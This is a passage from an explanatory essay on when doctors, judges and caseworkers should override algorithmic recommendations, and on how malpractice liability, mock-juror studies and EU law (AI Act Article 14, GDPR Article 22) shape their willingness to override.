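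This comparison can't separate the effect of recording a view from the effect of the advice. However, an earlier experiment with the same cases tested several ways of presenting the algorithm's prediction, and people did best when they made their own prediction first. The rule also produces the log that earned overrides depend on, because once a doctor has seen the recommendation, nobody can tell what she would have thought without it.

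Writing down the reason for an override takes little effort and lets others check it against the listed grounds. Green mentions written reasons and supervisors' approval as measures that still need testing. Reasons can easily become a formality, as they did when doctors dismissed drug alerts with "will monitor". A department should ask for the specific fact behind the override, such as "blood thinner not collected since May", and who confirmed it.

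How much a second reader helps depends on how well they distinguish right overrides from wrong ones. In the department with 20 doctors, suppose that a second doctor must approve every override, and approves 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Overrides would then add a net 220 correct decisions a year, whereas free overrides remove 300. But if the second doctor approves 80% of both kinds out of politeness, the department still loses 240. Second doctors would also have to review 2,000 overrides a year, so the department may prefer to send them only the overrides that would be most harmful if wrong or hardest to reverse.

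The second reader can share the work of oversight with others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes how an organization can divide it among several people, including experts who judge individual cases and others who deal with technical failures.

### Limiting the number of overrides

A cap on overrides might make people save them for the strongest cases. If each of the 20 doctors could make only ten overrides a year and used them all on facts that a list would include, the department would gain 120 correct decisions without needing the list. If they used them on disagreements chosen at random, it would lose 30.

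In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) worked out how to use a limited number of overrides. Their model is based on caseworkers who give scarce housing places to the neediest family unless they override the rule in favor of a family that would benefit more. A caseworker should use an override only if the gain now is larger than the expected value of saving the override for later.

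Suppose a decision-maker has one override left and two decisions to make. There is a 50% chance that overriding the second decision would gain a family six months of stable housing, and otherwise it would gain nothing. Saving the override is therefore worth three months on average, so she should use it on the first decision only if it would gain more than three months.

The model also implies that she should wait for exceptional cases if a few overrides bring enormous gains and most bring small ones, and use her overrides earlier if the gains are all similar.

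In records from homelessness services in St. Louis, overrides were most common on Mondays and early in the financial year. Pokharel and colleagues note that staffing and intake schedules could explain this. The records don't show whether a cap leads to better decisions. A strict cap can also be unfair, because the eleventh patient who has stopped taking his tablets needs a scan as much as the first did. It would be better for reaching the limit to trigger a review of the doctor's overrides, or of the system, than an automatic refusal.

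### What the system should show

Many designers would like to show users how uncertain a prediction is. In the college admissions experiment, Lee and colleagues varied only which model's score the officers saw and never told them that the scores were uncertain, so the experiment did not test this.

When the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be random. The plausible range runs from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 1.1. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so even a relative increase of a quarter is hard to rule out. The officers never saw an error bar, but the results suggest that officers like these wouldn't react much to one either.

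The Colorado tool displayed a probability in the bottom corner of the screen. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal to foster care, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The teams seem to have discussed only the score from 1 to 20, although 15 out of 20 sounds much worse than 14%. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* reports that confidence scores don't consistently help. A system should still show the probability prominently, because a doctor needs it to judge whether a new fact is strong enough to change the decision.

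Another approach is to design recommendations around what the person already knows. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) had 1,083 people each make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the applicants for engineering jobs were good, but only some of those for sales and communications were.

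| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The algorithm's best guess about each personality type | 76.2% |
| Its best guess, ignoring engineers | 81.6% |
| Its best guess, but silent on types B and C | 78.8% |
| Ignoring engineers, and silent on types B and C | 80.1% |

The second and third kinds of advice differed only for type E. At least half of all type E applicants were good, so the second kind recommended hiring them. The third kind left out the engineers, and fewer than half of the remaining applicants were good, so it recommended against hiring. Participants could ignore that advice for engineers, whom they already knew to be good, and use it for the applicants they were unsure about. Those given the third kind departed from the advice more often than those given the second (26% of the time, compared with 20%) and made better decisions.

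This design needs people who override, because anyone who followed the advice blindly would turn away good engineers. It also needs a designer who knows what the users know. McLaughlin and Spiess invented the applicants and gave everyone a chart showing which ones were good. A hospital would have to use its doctors' past mistakes to learn where they need help.

A system can also withhold advice that is unlikely to help. Noti and Chen trained a second model to show the algorithm's prediction only when it was probably better than the person's own, which was 37% of the time. People accepted this advice 74% of the time, compared with 31% when they always saw the prediction, and scored slightly higher (0.781 against 0.770). But they missed 51% of the defendants who went on to break their release terms, compared with 42% when they always saw the prediction, so a court that cared most about such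 misses might reasonably prefer to show it every time.

### Highlighting facts and adding inputs

A system could point out the few facts that matter most in a case instead of making a recommendation. Guo and Spiess (2026) simulated this in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, using data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul. Choosing ten facts to suit each home cut the loss from inaccurate estimates by more than half, compared with showing the same ten facts for every home. It even worked better than showing all 43 facts, because some facts mislead a reader more than they help.

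The system often chose surprising facts, because a reader can assume an ordinary number of bathrooms but can't guess an unusual one. Guo and Spiess recommend designing for readers who take the highlighted facts at face value and don't ask why the system chose them, since a more sophisticated scheme can badly mislead such readers. They modeled readers mathematically, so the idea still needs testing with people. One advantage is that staff can check a highlighted fact, unlike a bare score.

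If staff keep giving the same reason for overrides, the department should usually add that reason to the system's inputs. For example, a hospital whose doctors often discover that patients have stopped their blood thinners could connect the system to pharmacy records. The system would then also identify patients who had stopped but whose doctors never asked. At the same time, the hospital should remove "stopped the tablets" from the list of grounds for overriding, so that doctors don't count the fact twice. They should still be able to use that ground when the pharmacy record is wrong.

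The Colorado agency deliberately kept its tool's inputs narrow, partly to remind workers that their own diligence mattered. Grimon and Mills think this may have been essential to the tool's success. Workers who know that the tool doesn't use the allegation know what they have to add. But the trial didn't test a version with more inputs, so Grimon and Mills's explanation remains a guess. A hospital shouldn't withhold a useful fact from its system just so that doctors have something to add, when it could tell them which facts the system uses.

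### When people get used to a system

An override policy that works in the first month may not work after a year. With practice, people may learn when to trust a system, but they may also stop checking it or start ignoring its warnings. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

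Suppose doctors who have never used a system are right 70% of the time. On their first day with it they are right 80% of the time, but after a year they have grown careless and are right only 74% of the time. If the system then breaks down, they are right 64% of the time. A one-day test would show a gain of ten percentage points, but the lasting gain is four. Wang and Baiocchi call the six-point drop during use the habituation effect. The drop in the doctors' accuracy without the system, from 70% to 64%, is the skilling effect, which can also be positive if using a system teaches people something.

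One proposal for measuring this is to give some staff the system throughout, give others no access, and have the rest start or stop using it at different times. A department that already plans to introduce a system gradually could choose at random who starts first. It could also have everyone decide a few cases each month without the system, in situations where a mistake would do little harm.

Permission to override freely should therefore expire, perhaps after a year, and a doctor should have to earn it again with recent cases. The department should also recheck the records after any major update to the system, since a doctor who was good at catching the old version's mistakes may not be good at catching the new one's.

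## How law and the fear of blame affect overriding

A doctor who has a good reason and permission to override a system may still follow it because she is afraid of blame. Suppose an AI flags a possible bleed on a brain scan, but the radiologist thinks the bright spot is only calcium. Nobody will mention it if she dismisses the flag and is right, but if she is wrong, a lawyer may ask her in court why she ignored a correct warning. Ordering another scan protects her, but the patient has to go through it and somebody has to pay for it.

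### How jurors see a radiologist who disagreed with AI

Courts have set few precedents on this, so researchers test it with mock jurors. The best-known experiment, by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a patient or family suing a radiologist over a missed brain bleed or lung cancer. Each person read one of five versions. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided against the radiologist in each version.

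| What jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had correctly flagged an abnormality that the radiologist dismissed, the share of jurors siding with her was about 17 percentage points lower in the brain-bleed case and 13 points lower in the cancer case than when no AI was used. The AI's agreement with her made no clear difference unless jurors were also told how rarely it misses an abnormality. Telling jurors about the AI's false alarms helped her a lot in the brain-bleed case. It may not have helped at all in the cancer case, where the difference was under six points between groups of about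 136 people and could easily be chance.

Some of the extra blame is fair, because a flag is evidence and gives a radiologist more reason to look closely. If half the flags are real, she also needs a strong reason to dismiss one, so the 50% figure is a weak defense on its own. But the jurors read only about a flag that turned out to be correct, which can cause hindsight bias. They weren't told about any false alarms she may have rightly dismissed that month.

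The same team published a second experiment in March 2026, in which 282 people read the same brain-bleed case. Nearly 75% sided against a radiologist who looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. Only 53% did so when she had read the scan before seeing the flag and again afterwards, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The experiment can't show whether participants valued the second look or the independent first one. Either way, recording her own reading first gives a radiologist some legal protection, and the habit is worth having anyway if she has the time.

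### Departing towards usual care

When a doctor rejects an AI's advice, jurors seem to care about what the doctor did instead. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommends either the standard dose of a drug or five times that dose, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. American adults rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, with higher ratings meaning less blame.

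In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Americans and Germans. They included 248 German doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas American courts use juries.

| AI's advice and the doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
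|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give standard care, since she departed from both the AI and usual care. In the 2020 sample, a doctor who rejected advice to give an unusual dose and gave the usual one was rated slightly lower than a doctor who accepted the advice. The two were rated about equally in the later samples.

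In Bernstein's study, disagreeing with the AI brought radiologists much more blame, whereas it brought these doctors little or none if they chose standard treatment. A radiologist who misses a bleed has no standard treatment to fall back on, which probably explains much of the difference. The dosing experiments had no version without AI, so they can't show whether its presence made the doctor worse off. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law needn't keep doctors from using AI, which could well be true even if the law also makes them reluctant to contradict it.

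### A recommendation as cover

Judges can't usually be sued for their rulings, but they can lose elections. An algorithmic recommendation lets them deflect some of the blame for a ruling. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a rare opportunity to measure the effect of such recommendations.

In Kentucky, court officers phoned judges with the details of each arrest, which could include an algorithm's rating of the defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate, but the algorithm stayed the same. Judges who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

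After the law introduced the recommendation, release without money bail rose from 31% to 46% among low- and moderate-risk defendants, and from 16% to about 22% among those just below the high-risk cut-off. Judges could already get the ratings, so the recommendation should have changed very little if they used it only as information about the defendant. The law also made it compulsory to discuss the ratings, which judges had previously used in about 80% of cases. After allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants just below the cut-off.

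Albright's explanation is that judges can now blame the legislature if a defendant they release commits a crime. The data fit this explanation but don't show the judges' motives. Some judges may simply have followed lawmakers' clear wishes.

The protection from blame that a recommendation offers can also improve decisions. Bail judges have a selfish reason to be too harsh, because only mistaken releases come to light. A recommendation to release counteracts that incentive, though a recommendation to detain adds to it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow "detain" recommendations just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

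### How fear wastes what people know

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) modeled this problem mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, the decision-maker shares the organization's goals but suffers an extra penalty if she departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong.

For the radiologist, let F be the harm of a needless follow-up scan, M the harm of a missed bleed, and B the blame she expects if she misses one that the AI flagged. If p is the chance of a bleed, she orders the follow-up when

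p > F / (F + M + B).

Say a missed bleed is 49 times as bad as a needless scan. Without blame, her threshold is 1/50, or 2%. If the blame feels about as bad to her as the miss itself (B = 50), the threshold falls to 1%.

Suppose the AI flags 1,000 scans. On 400 of them the radiologist sees what looks like calcium, and only six of those patients (1.5%) have a bleed. The other 600 clearly need a follow-up. Fear of blame leads her to order a follow-up for all 1,000 instead of only the 600, so the hospital pays for a radiologist but gets the AI's decision every time. The 400 extra follow-ups catch six bleeds. Catching one bleed is worth 49 needless scans, so catching six justifies 294, but 394 of the extra scans are needless.

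McLaughlin and Spiess use an even simpler example, in which a judge and an algorithm each hold half of the evidence. Each sees a separate random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant will offend if the two add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends jail when its number is above 1/2. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the results are:

| Who decides | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Judge with no recommendation | 25% |
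| Algorithm alone | 25% |
| Judge who combines the recommendation with her own number | 12.5% |
| Judge too afraid ever to depart from the recommendation | 25% |

The third judge releases defendants when her own number is up to 3/4 if the algorithm recommends release, but only up to 1/4 if it recommends jail. The fourth judge has the same information but does not benefit from it. McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that a recommendation can be worse than none, and suggest that systems give no recommendation when their predictions are least certain.

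The model assumes that people would combine the evidence correctly if they weren't afraid. Most of the bail judges described earlier did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so a little more fear might have improved their results. But fear discourages the overrides that would look worst in court or in a newspaper, and those aren't necessarily the ones with the weakest reasons.

### What the law asks

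Under American malpractice law, the question is mostly whether the doctor acted as a reasonable or ordinary doctor would have in the circumstances, and German law is similar. In theory, this is close to the question of whether an override was justified, but a jury decides it after hearing how the case ended.

The EU's AI Act also regulates the design of "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or can "disregard, override or reverse the output". Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits and stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much. Another article requires organizations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training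 and authority.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. That year, EU lawmakers agreed on amendments that moved the date to December 2, 2027 for most of these systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorizes or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

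This rule can still apply when a person makes the final decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

Neither law specifies when or how often staff should override the system. Staff can examine every case properly and still agree with the system 99 times in 100, but they need the time, information and authority to disagree in the remaining case. A legal power to override doesn't protect staff from blame for using it.

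### The doctors' call for protection

In November 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. It wants developers to carry liability insurance and publish performance data, and it wants hospitals that require staff to use a particular product to be held responsible for its harmful errors (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*).

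The AMA has a point, because an AI may base a plausible recommendation on incomplete lab results, and the doctor may have no way of checking. Contracts can also shift responsibility to the doctor. In an Alabama case about a patient's death, the developer of a heart-screening tool escaped liability because the tool's license left final medical decisions to doctors.

But such a legal shield could make good overrides rarer. It would protect doctors who follow a wrong recommendation, but not those who override a right one. In the brain-bleed experiment, 50% of jurors sided against the radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% did when the AI had flagged it. If the law reduced the first figure to zero and left the second unchanged, following the AI would become the legally safe choice in almost every case, even when the doctor knows something the AI doesn't.

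Lawmakers could reduce this problem by giving a doctor who overrides the AI the same legal protection as one who follows it, provided she has a specific reason that she has checked and written down. They could also deny protection to a doctor who followed the AI despite knowing a decisive fact against its recommendation.

### Legally safe and justified

Fear of blame doesn't always lead doctors to follow the system, because their legal risk also depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed. Tobia and colleagues make this point about a doctor who is sure that the AI's advice is wrong. As a rough illustration, assume every harmed patient sues and juries decide against 50% of doctors who followed the AI and 73% of those who overrode it.

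| Patients harmed if the doctor follows the AI | Patients harmed if she overrides it | Chance of losing a lawsuit if she follows | Chance if she overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 10% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 5.8% |

In the first row, the doctor has something like a broken-leg fact, and overriding is better for both her and her patients. In the second, her reason is sound but weaker, and overriding prevents harm to two patients in every hundred but raises her own legal risk. With these figures, overriding lowers her legal risk only if it cuts the chance of harm by almost a third, so the overrides that doctors are most likely to be deterred from making are justified ones with modest benefits.

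A decision can also be legally safe without being justified. The radiologist who orders 400 follow-ups for what she believes is calcium will probably never have to defend any of them in court. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), Bernstein raises the concern that doctors will order extra scans and exams to protect themselves, which drives up costs and makes patients anxious.

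A hospital can narrow the gap by having radiologists record their own reading first, keeping figures on the AI's false alarms that could be shown to a jury, and supporting staff whose overrides were reasonable at the time. If the patient is well enough to talk, the radiologist can tell him that the AI flagged his scan but she thinks it is calcium, say how sure she is, and ask whether he wants another scan.
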